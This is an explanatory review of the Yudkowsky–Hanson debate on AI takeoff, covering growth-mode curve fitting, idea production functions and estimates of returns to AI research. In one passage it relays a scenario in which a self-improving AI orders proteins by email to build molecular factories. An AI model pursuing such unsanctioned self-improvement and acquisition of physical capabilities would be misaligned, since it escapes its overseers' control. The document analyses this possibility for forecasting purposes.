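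Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in this way. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The reactor's k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because it depended on the small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

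The reactor also shows that the speed of growth past the threshold depends on how long each round takes. The same k produced growth 1,200 times faster when rounds were shorter. If each of an AI's improvements were 1 percent larger than the last, their size would double after about 70 rounds. That would take about 70 years if each round involved a year of building new hardware, but only a little over an hour if each round took a minute. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because an AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal access to existing computers, without waiting for new factories.

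He gave another reason why progress was unlikely to match human timescales. A processor running at 2 gigahertz performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered this a narrow range for an AI's progress to fall into. The argument works only if the AI's progress does not depend on slower processes. If it needs factories, physical experiments or human decisions, a pace of months or years would not be a coincidence.

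The 2013 report describes three cases. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, perhaps because each extra gain takes exponentially more work. For example, if the return is the base-2 logarithm of the work invested, a million units of work return about 20 units, and adding those 20 to the next investment raises the return by only 0.00003. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. In "intelligence combustion", the middle case, k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades.

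The world economy doesn't fit easily with the claim that the middle range is narrow, since people reinvest its output and it has stayed in that range. Hanson made the related point that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, yet together produce exponential growth with rare jumps to faster rates. Yudkowsky attributes this to people being unable to reinvest their gains in better brains. But discoveries may also have become harder about as fast as the resources for making them grew. If so, the same difficulty could restrain an AI. The historical record alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

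Yudkowsky's claim ruled out some outcomes. He did not expect programmers to be able to push an AI that hardly modifies itself past the level of a very smart human and see it keep improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion. He also ruled out a future, which he took to be Hanson's, in which many specialized AIs trade skills and speed up the whole economy. He allowed for a few exceptions, including the possibility that intelligent designers of minds would meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

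### The evidence from human evolution

If better minds quickly become harder to find, a self-improving AI will stall. Yudkowsky's main evidence against this comes from hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Natural selection had no insight and, he assumed, worked at a roughly constant rate, so steeply diminishing returns should have slowed its progress. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is also only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, although humans can build things far beyond anything chimpanzees make. He concluded that the search for better brains met no diminishing returns "up to at least the human level".

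Hanson answered that the factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show this, and at the end of the debate he still couldn't follow the argument. His doubt is reasonable. Diminishing returns concern how much searching natural selection had to do, and brain size doesn't measure that, since a brain four times as large could have been extremely hard to find.

The time between species is better evidence, but only if selection for intelligence stayed about equally strong. Yudkowsky acknowledged that selection on brain genes had been stronger among human ancestors, though not a thousand times stronger. In 2013, he called his comparison of the intervals "incredibly oversimplified". He also discussed a possible bias, because any species able to ask how hard intelligence was to evolve must come from a lineage in which it did.

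It is also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from better brains. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Pope attributes the sudden human leap to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so the next generation has to learn it again. Once people could build on what earlier generations had learned, their achievements rose sharply without any sudden improvement in how well each person learned. If Pope is right, the difference between human and chimpanzee technology overstates how much natural selection improved the brain. He adds that developers don't train AI by repeatedly discarding what it has learned, so the human leap isn't evidence that AI will make a similar one.

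Hominids provide no direct evidence about minds beyond the human level. Yudkowsky argued that nothing is special about that level and that human thought has many visible flaws. He estimated that scientists spend so much time on false leads and old ideas that correcting such flaws could speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The flaws show that better minds are possible, but they don't show how hard it is to design one.

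### Hockey-stick business plans

Hanson compared the flat-or-explosive claim to the business plans of internet start-ups, which often forecast "hockey-stick" growth, a slow start followed by a steep rise. He imagined a company that seeks a $1 million investment and reports that almost all the models of demand it tried fall into two groups. In the slow group investors lose most of their money, and in the fast group they make billions. Even a 0.1 percent chance of a $2 billion profit is worth $2 million on average, so the investment looks excellent.

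Hanson objects that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Few nations or species grow a thousandfold either, though their dynamics can be just as complex. Fast growth may occur in half of the possible models and still be rare in reality. He estimates that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. Doing so in a week would mean doubling about every two and a half hours.

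Yudkowsky replied that most AI designs would fail, but that companies such as Microsoft and Google show that steep growth happens. He attributed many of the limits on companies to poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of managing large organizations, which he thought would not apply to a single mind. He also rejected Hanson's timetable. He expected researchers to spend some years bringing an AI to the critical point. The AI would then need another two to six orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology, the ability to build machines from individual molecules, and would grow further after that.

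Hanson didn't deny that explosions can happen, but he answered that finding models in which one happens is weak evidence that one will. He also argued that we should generally expect diminishing returns because people usually make the easiest improvements first.

Hanson is right that a share of possible models is not a probability. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to curves that fit history, which would be a better basis for a forecast, but he didn't fit any in 2008. In 2013, he proposed, as an open problem, writing down such curves and checking which ones history rules out.

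## Growth modes and idea production in economics

People had been fitting curves to long-run growth for decades before Yudkowsky posed that problem. Hanson's side of the debate uses two abstractions from this work. Growth modes are long periods of steady growth into which history can be divided, and Hanson bases his forecast of a sudden jump on them. The idea production function, which is part of mainstream growth economics, is an equation that calculates the rate of technical progress from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. Economists have tested it far more than they have tested growth modes.

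### Three growth modes

Hanson modeled world output over the past two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Most of his 54 data points came from the economic historian Brad DeLong. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so DeLong estimated it from population, reasoning that most people had lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, that put the population two million years ago at about 10,000.

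His model treats the economy as a combination of parts that each grow at a constant rate. A fast-growing part can be too small to notice for a long time and then become the largest. For example, if one part starts at 1,000 units and doubles every 1,000 years, and another starts at 1 unit and doubles every 100 years, the second overtakes the first after about 1,100 years. The growth rate of the whole economy then rises to match the second part's.

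Simply adding the parts together required four of them, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that Hanson found hard to interpret. He preferred a formula that needs only three:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new parts of the economy. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. A higher a makes the change from old to new more abrupt, and a value close to zero makes it very gradual. The table shows the results, with the growth of animal brains added as an earlier mode for comparison.

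| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings it contributed | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 (in brain size) | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 140 times |

The transition to farming was sharp (a = 2.4), which Hanson attributed to hunters and farmers competing for the same land and labor. The transition to industry was very gradual (a = 0.094), perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming in return. When he wrote, world output was doubling only about every 15 years rather than every 6.3, which he explained by saying that the transition was still only half complete.

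Hanson assumed that the next mode's speedup would equal one of the last three. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. If industry contributed as many doublings as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it contributed as many as brain growth, the date would be 2072. Another way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson suggested that a faster mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In the abstract of the final version, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

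In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson forecast an economy that doubles every week to month. The article uses a doubling time of 15 years for industry and past speedups of 60 and 250 times, which together imply a new doubling time of about three weeks to three months. His forecast fits his earlier figure of 6.3 years for industry better.

### How well the modes predict

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the next hundred years. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred three-part model predicted only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as in the earlier fit, but the date when industry would dominate moved from 2020 to 2060. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates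 more reliably than dates.

His three-part model implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Growth hasn't approached the predicted six-year doubling time. This has a limited effect on the forecast, because starting from a doubling time of 19 years would still give a next mode in which output doubles every four to seven weeks.

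The bigger weakness is the small number of transitions. Hanson used three speedups, but one compares the growth of brains with the growth of an economy. He acknowledged that brain size isn't obviously a kind of output, and excluding that case leaves two. In a later version, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias, he counts five jumps, going back to genomes that doubled every half billion years. These extra cases add little, because the analyst has to choose a new growing quantity for each era, and a different choice would give a different speedup.

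Growth modes are also less established than Hanson's general argument suggests. He criticized Yudkowsky for using abstractions that few others had adopted, but he had written in his own original paper that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modeled long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes. Twenty years after that paper, Roodman still described the work as "sui generis in the literature". Hanson took exponential growth from standard economics, but he came up with extrapolating from one growth mode to the next himself.

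### A smooth curve through the same history

The other way to describe this history is as one continuous acceleration. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve on which the growth rate rises with size. In Roodman's notation:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is the size of the population or economy, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that date as Friday, November 13, 2026.

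Hanson compared his models with the best curve of this kind. The curve reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, against 1.7 percent for his three-part model. The comparison favors Hanson's model partly because that model has eight adjustable constants, while von Foerster's curve has three. A more flexible model should fit better even if history was really one continuous acceleration with random disturbances.

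Roodman, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built such disturbances into the curve as random shocks that affect growth at every moment and have lasting effects. An epidemic might delay an invention by centuries, and all later growth with it. Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, he found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Since the doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years, the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6. If this series continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within about 41 years, ending by 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047.

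Most of his data points fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier data. On his graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are "gentle undulations" around a straight line. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure doesn't include the much larger chance that the model is wrong.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which the laws of physics rule out. He suggests that output might still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something essential such as natural resources. He also points to a conflict with recent history, since output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820 rather than accelerating.

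The choice between jumps and a smooth curve depends heavily on what happened before 1500, and the data for that period are poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that a widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seems to derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The economist Michael Kremer relied on these estimates in 1993. DeLong used the same source for those millennia, so Hanson's model depends on it too.

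Even moderate errors in the estimates can change the pattern of growth. Suppose estimates show output doubling every 900 years between the years 1 and 1500, about a 3.2-fold increase. If true output in the year 1 was 1.5 times the estimate, output grew only 2.1-fold and its doubling time was nearly 1,400 years. Growth before the year 1 must then have been faster than estimated, so much of the apparent acceleration between the two periods disappears.

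Garfinkel tested the claim that, until the 20th century, the economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size. He found very little support for it. Growth clearly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-time change explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend. The archaeological data he considered most reliable were weak evidence against the trend. He concluded that there is less reason to expect a future growth explosion than people might otherwise suppose.

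His claim corresponds to a B of 1, whereas Roodman estimated 0.55. Any B above zero eventually leads to an explosion, so evidence against strict proportionality isn't enough to rule one out. A reader who replied to Garfinkel agreed that the early data were very noisy, but thought people should therefore fall back on whichever explanation was more plausible beforehand. The reader favored smooth acceleration because it needs fewer constants and three exponentials fit the data since 1500, which are better, "terribly".

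The reader saw a good reason for growth to jump when farming began. If food comes partly from gathering and partly from crops, and only the crop portion increases steadily, total growth will speed up once crops become a large share. The reader had more trouble finding a comparably simple reason for a jump at the Industrial Revolution. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* judges the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

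The past data underconstrain the forecasts, because several abstractions fit the data but predict different futures. Hanson's modes predict a jump within about a century, Roodman's curve predicts an explosion around 2047, and Garfinkel's one-time transition doesn't predict any further acceleration. More careful curve fitting is unlikely to settle which is right, because the early data are consistent with all three.

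### The idea production function

Most growth economists explain growth by its causes rather than by its shape. They begin with the premise that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. A second factory needs its own building and workers, but it can use the same design as the first. If doubling the workers and equipment doubles output, doubling the stock of ideas as well should more than double output.

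Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this point in 1990, and Charles Jones revised it in 1995. One equation covers both versions:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the amount of research labor, A is the existing stock of ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.75, they find only about 1.7 times as many, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ determines how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help, for example by providing better instruments, and negative if they leave only harder discoveries to make.

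Romer's version sets both exponents to 1. Dividing both sides by A then gives a growth rate of δL, so doubling the number of researchers should permanently double the growth rate. Jones objected that research effort had grown enormously without any such increase. He proposed that φ is below 1, which changes what growth depends on. Dividing the general equation by A gives the growth rate g of the stock of ideas:

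g = δ × L^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If research labor grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting them equal gives:

g = λn/(1 − φ)

The long-run growth rate therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. The table gives the result when λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year.

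| φ | Effect of past ideas on new ones | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | They help | 6% |
| 0 | None | 3% |
| −2 | They make new ones much harder to find | 1% |

If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers stops growing, new ideas keep arriving but the growth rate falls toward zero. With φ at 0, for example, the same number of ideas arrives every year and adds a shrinking percentage to the total. A fixed number of researchers produces constant exponential growth only if φ is exactly 1, and explosive growth if φ is above 1. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, objects that theories of steady growth typically need a precise balance of this kind, which data on individual firms and products don't support.

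The same equation can produce accelerating growth if better technology leads to more people. If, as a simplification, the number of researchers is proportional to A, then the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1). With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A, which is close to Roodman's estimate for the whole economy. Because φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers would produce slower growth as ideas accumulate, but here the number of researchers grows fast enough to outweigh that effect.

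In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this reasoning to explain both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of the past 150. For most of history, more output supported a larger population, which found more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop ended when richer families began having fewer children. Growth then depended on n, which no longer rose with output.

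This explanation has the advantage of identifying a cause for the change. But Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. Research labor can grow faster than the population while the share of workers in research rises, but that share can't rise forever. If this shift into research has sustained recent growth, the steady rate is temporary.

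### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested the claim that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. They started from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number. It should stay constant if φ is 1, as Romer assumed.

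Research productivity fell in almost every area studied. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 version of the paper, research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, it halves about every ten years.

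For the whole US economy, the same version found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5 percent a year, according to a passage quoted in True Economics (2017). Of the publicly traded companies the researchers studied, more than 85 percent showed steady, rapid declines, according to a Stanford press release, *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017). The average decline was about 10 percent a year. The company results are harder to interpret because the researchers measured progress by sales, market value, employment and revenue per worker, and a company's sales can stall because a competitor's research went well.

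These figures give a rough estimate of φ. If λ is 1, research productivity falls at a rate of (1 − φ)g. Chip density grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 35 percent a year, so 1 − φ is about 0.2 and φ is about 0.8. If technology in the US economy improved at about the same rate as output per person, 1.7 percent a year, 1 − φ is about 3 and φ is about −2. Forecasts based on these two values would be very different. Good evidence that φ is below 1 is therefore not good evidence for any particular value in a new field.

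DeLong, whose data Hanson had used, questioned the word "harder" in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, an increase of more than 30 million times. Another doubling would add 30 million times as much density as the first did, so he wasn't surprised that it should take 25 times as many researchers (he used 25 instead of 18). By this measure, each researcher was adding more than a million times as much density as before. Finding improvements of a fixed size had therefore become far easier, although improving density by a fixed percentage had become harder.

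DeLong identifies the main weakness in how the researchers measure output. They count a constant percentage growth in technology as a constant amount of research output, which makes sense only if progress is naturally exponential. Suppose 100 scientists always add one unit of technology a year. When the total is 10 units, technology grows by 10 percent a year, and when it reaches 100 units, it grows by 1 percent. Measured research productivity has fallen by 90 percent, even though each scientist still adds the same amount of technology each year.

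Some newer work finds that the economy as a whole behaves this way. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Those amounts increased only occasionally, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested this again across countries and periods. Its statistical comparison favored constant amounts even when it began with a strong assumption that constant percentages were more likely. Professional forecasts of productivity also fit the additive model better.

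The choice of measure matters much more for chips than for the economy. Growth of 1.7 percent a year for 80 years multiplies technology by about four. Measuring growth in absolute amounts instead of percentages would therefore shrink the 41-fold decline in US research productivity to about tenfold, which is still large. For chips, the same change turns an 18-fold decline into an enormous rise. The economy-wide result is therefore better evidence that ideas have become harder to find in an absolute sense, although it depends on counting research effort correctly. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that most small improvements come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. If so, the figures for research labor leave out much of the effort.

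Nintil, a blog on science and technology, describes a 2020 study by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the method outside the United States and found that research productivity was falling there too. But the study used the same measure, so it doesn't answer DeLong's objection.

### Recombinant growth

In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that people come up with new ideas by combining old ones, a process the idea production function doesn't specify. Edison's electric light, for example, combined electricity with the older idea of a glowing filament. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500.

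*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas. In each round, researchers try every pair of ideas they haven't tried before, and 1 percent of those pairs produce a useful new idea.

| Round | Total ideas |
|---|---|
| Start | 100 |
| 1 | 149 |
| 2 | 210 |
| 3 | 319 |
| 4 | 607 |
| 5 | 1,939 |
| 6 | 18,889 |

Growth looks roughly exponential for several rounds and then becomes much faster than exponential. In practice, researchers would soon be unable to try every pair, because the sixth round alone requires about 1.7 million trials. From then on, the rate of progress depends on how many combinations people have the time and money to try, not on how many exist.

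Recombinant growth came up in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate after Yudkowsky remarked that economics didn't seem to deal much with where new knowledge comes from. Commenters sent him papers on growth theory, including some that used the idea. He objected that nobody had observed ideas recombining in an experiment, and that anyone who tried to build an AI on the theory would soon learn how little it explains about invention. He also doubted that good ideas are so plentiful, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at the suggestion.

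His more important objection was that any other theory with "more ideas than people to exploit them" would fit the data equally well. Once there are more combinations than people can try, this theory's predictions depend only on that fact. If researchers can try 10,000 combinations a year and 1 percent are useful, they find 100 ideas a year, whether the combinations are pairs, triples or something else. Yudkowsky thought economists should simply state the assumption that there are more ideas than people can exploit, and leave out the mathematics of combinations.

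The number of possible combinations of ideas could matter a great deal if trials became much faster. Suppose there are 10,000 ideas, which make about 50 million pairs or 167 billion triples. At a billion trials a year, the pairs would run out in less than three weeks, while the triples would last 167 years even if no new ideas were added. At 10,000 trials a year, either supply would last for thousands of years, so the historical record from a slow period would look the same in both cases and couldn't be used to predict which would happen at the faster rate.

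Hanson asked what Yudkowsky was concluding from an important model having some unrealistic features, and whether he thought the whole field was useless. Yudkowsky replied that he was only using the model as an example and that it might well be a fine theory. His criticism is sound for recombination, but it applies less to the idea production function, which economists have tested and revised. Romer's version predicts constant research productivity, but Bloom and colleagues found a large decline.

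### Research done by people

Hanson trusted theories of growth because economists had tested them for decades, but all of their data came from economies in which people did the research. People take about two decades to raise and educate, and nobody can copy them. Even in the chip industry, research labor grew by only about 7 percent a year, an 18-fold rise over roughly four decades. Economists have estimated λ and φ from changes of this size. They have no data on an economy in which research labor doubles every few months, as it might if AI systems supplied it.

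Higher output was also slow to increase research labor. When more food led to more people, some of whom eventually made discoveries, each round of feedback took at least a generation. In modern economies, companies can spend more on research, but they have to hire from a limited number of qualified people. Yudkowsky similarly thought the standard models might suit "a human economy investing a usual fraction of money in R&D", but that calculating what happens when research itself becomes cheaper to buy was "another matter entirely".

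## Models of AI systems that do AI research

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), written ten years before the debate, modeled what might happen if an economy could buy workers as easily as it buys computers. More recent models apply similar economics to AI research alone. Their results, like Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement, depend on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

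### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson started from a standard production function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

In the model, Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. In the extended model, L also includes machines intelligent enough to replace people. At first, such machines cost too much for anyone to build. Once computers are cheap enough, investors start buying these machines, and their numbers can grow as fast as the demand for labor.

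In his main example, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. The difference arises mainly because machine workers make labor, which has an exponent of 0.25, get cheaper along with computers. Without them, only ordinary computers get cheaper, and their exponent is 0.02. If people kept some jobs for themselves, so that human labor had an exponent of 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months.

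The machines in this example produce more goods, but they don't speed up invention, because Hanson fixed the rate of technical progress in advance. He told a reader on a mailing list in October 1998 that economists agreed less about how to model progress that depends on the economy. In reply to the suggestion that intelligent machines would also manage capital better than people, he said that standard models already covered such gains, unless there was a particular reason to expect them to come at a different rate.

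Hanson's paper also includes a variant in which technology improves with production experience, and its results are much more extreme. The economy again doubles every 16 years when people supply all the labor. Shifting 0.009 of labor's 0.25 exponent to machines cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and shifting 0.01 makes growth accelerate indefinitely. Hanson preferred the version with fixed progress because he wanted conservative estimates.

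Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that the model leaves out agents smarter than any human, so it can't show whether they would invent still smarter ones. His own 1996 example, in which AI systems design the computers they run on, included faster minds but not smarter ones. Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* that the example seemed to make the pace of hardware progress proportional to the thinking devoted to it. He doubted that twice as many hardware researchers would make progress twice as fast, and noted that past increases in their number hadn't had that effect. The later finding that it took 18 times as many researchers to maintain the pace of Moore's law supports his doubt. But progress can still accelerate as research gets harder if the number of researchers grows fast enough.

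### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013, Yudkowsky was describing self-improvement in economic terms, using "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to mean what an AI gains by putting cognitive work into better algorithms or more and faster computers. His three cases, with k below 1, just above 1 and far above 1, reflect different views of how large those returns are.

In his scenario for k below 1, returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. Engineers in this scenario can build an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve only logarithmically more than one copy does.

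If k is just above 1, AI systems gradually take over the world economy's cognitive work, and each contributes at most a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is far above 1, a single AI improves itself on existing hardware until it can design proteins. It then orders the proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories.

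Whether returns are logarithmic depends on how researchers measure them. In a blind search, each doubling of effort adds one bit of optimization power. If each bit added a fixed amount to an AI's research output, returns would be logarithmic and progress would fizzle out. If each bit doubled its research output, returns would be proportional to effort. The RNA molecules described earlier fall in between, since ten more bits made them bind about ten times as tightly. If research output followed the same pattern, ten times the effort would roughly double it. A forecast therefore requires knowing how bits translate into research output, which the definition of optimization power doesn't specify.

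The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Here optimization power means the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, which is different from Yudkowsky's measure in bits. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI supplies most of its own design effort, its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance stays constant and faster when recalcitrance falls.

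Bostrom acknowledged that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. Until then, it fits any history, because one can always attribute slow progress to high recalcitrance. The idea production function has a similar structure. Research effort, δL^λ, takes the place of optimization power, and A^φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. Economists can count researchers and measure some kinds of technology, so they can estimate λ and φ.

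### The condition for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows.

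If each doubling instead takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the second doubling needs three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes less time than the one before, and in theory infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

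The idea production function gives the same condition in general form. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. On fixed hardware, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

improvement per year = constant × A^(λ + φ)

Progress accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to:

r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before.

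| λ | φ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | Progress slows |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | All doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.57 | All doublings fit into about 2.3 times the length of the first |

The last row uses the rough estimate of φ for computer chips from the previous section. With these figures, Yudkowsky's 1996 series would take 4.7 years instead of four. Hanson was therefore right that its assumption about researchers was too strong, but correcting it hardly changes the result. The more serious problem is that the series leaves out the time needed to build factories for new chips.

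The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ is 1 and φ is about 0.17, r is again 1.2, but all the doublings together take about nine times as long as the first, instead of 15 times.

Whether r exceeds 1 may also matter less in the short run than it seems. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and in theory the infinite series of doublings ends in under three months.

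### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. The formula for long-run growth in the previous section, g = λn/(1 − φ), implies that r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a study that found the typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems. They estimate that the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which makes r about 4.

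Eth and Davidson also collected estimates for particular kinds of software, which ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. These estimates mostly cover efficiency, so they also allowed for new abilities and for improvements made after a model's main training, which gave a range of about 1 to 4 for AI software. They then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had steadily growing computing power. Both adjustments rest largely on judgment.

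*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models using two measures of research effort. The first, the number of published papers, gives a central estimate of 1.89. The second combines OpenAI's computing spending and staff, which grew at continuously compounded rates of 130 percent and 85 percent a year. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight makes research effort grow by about 115 percent a year. Dividing the growth in software efficiency, about 110 percent a year, by that figure gives an r of roughly 0.96.

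Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used the cost of running models instead of training them, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a company can afford. He combined one estimate based on running costs with three based on training costs. Efficiency grew by 92 percent a year and research staff by 86 percent, which gives an r of 1.07.

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
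|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with growing computing power | | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with fixed computing power | | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, using papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, using papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, using OpenAI's resources | about 0.96 | |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

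Ho and Whitfill's two results for language models fall on opposite sides of the threshold, although they describe the same technology. Both use poor measures of research effort. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that most language models now use. Counting one company's resources leaves out academic research, which Ho and Whitfill suspect grew more slowly than the companies' own. If so, including it would raise r.

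They also doubt that the equation holds when research effort grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. It puts no limit on parallel work, so it implies that an enormous number of researchers would make almost unlimited progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gives a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year. Because the range for r is so wide, that probability depends largely on judgment about which values are plausible.

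### Computing power for experiments

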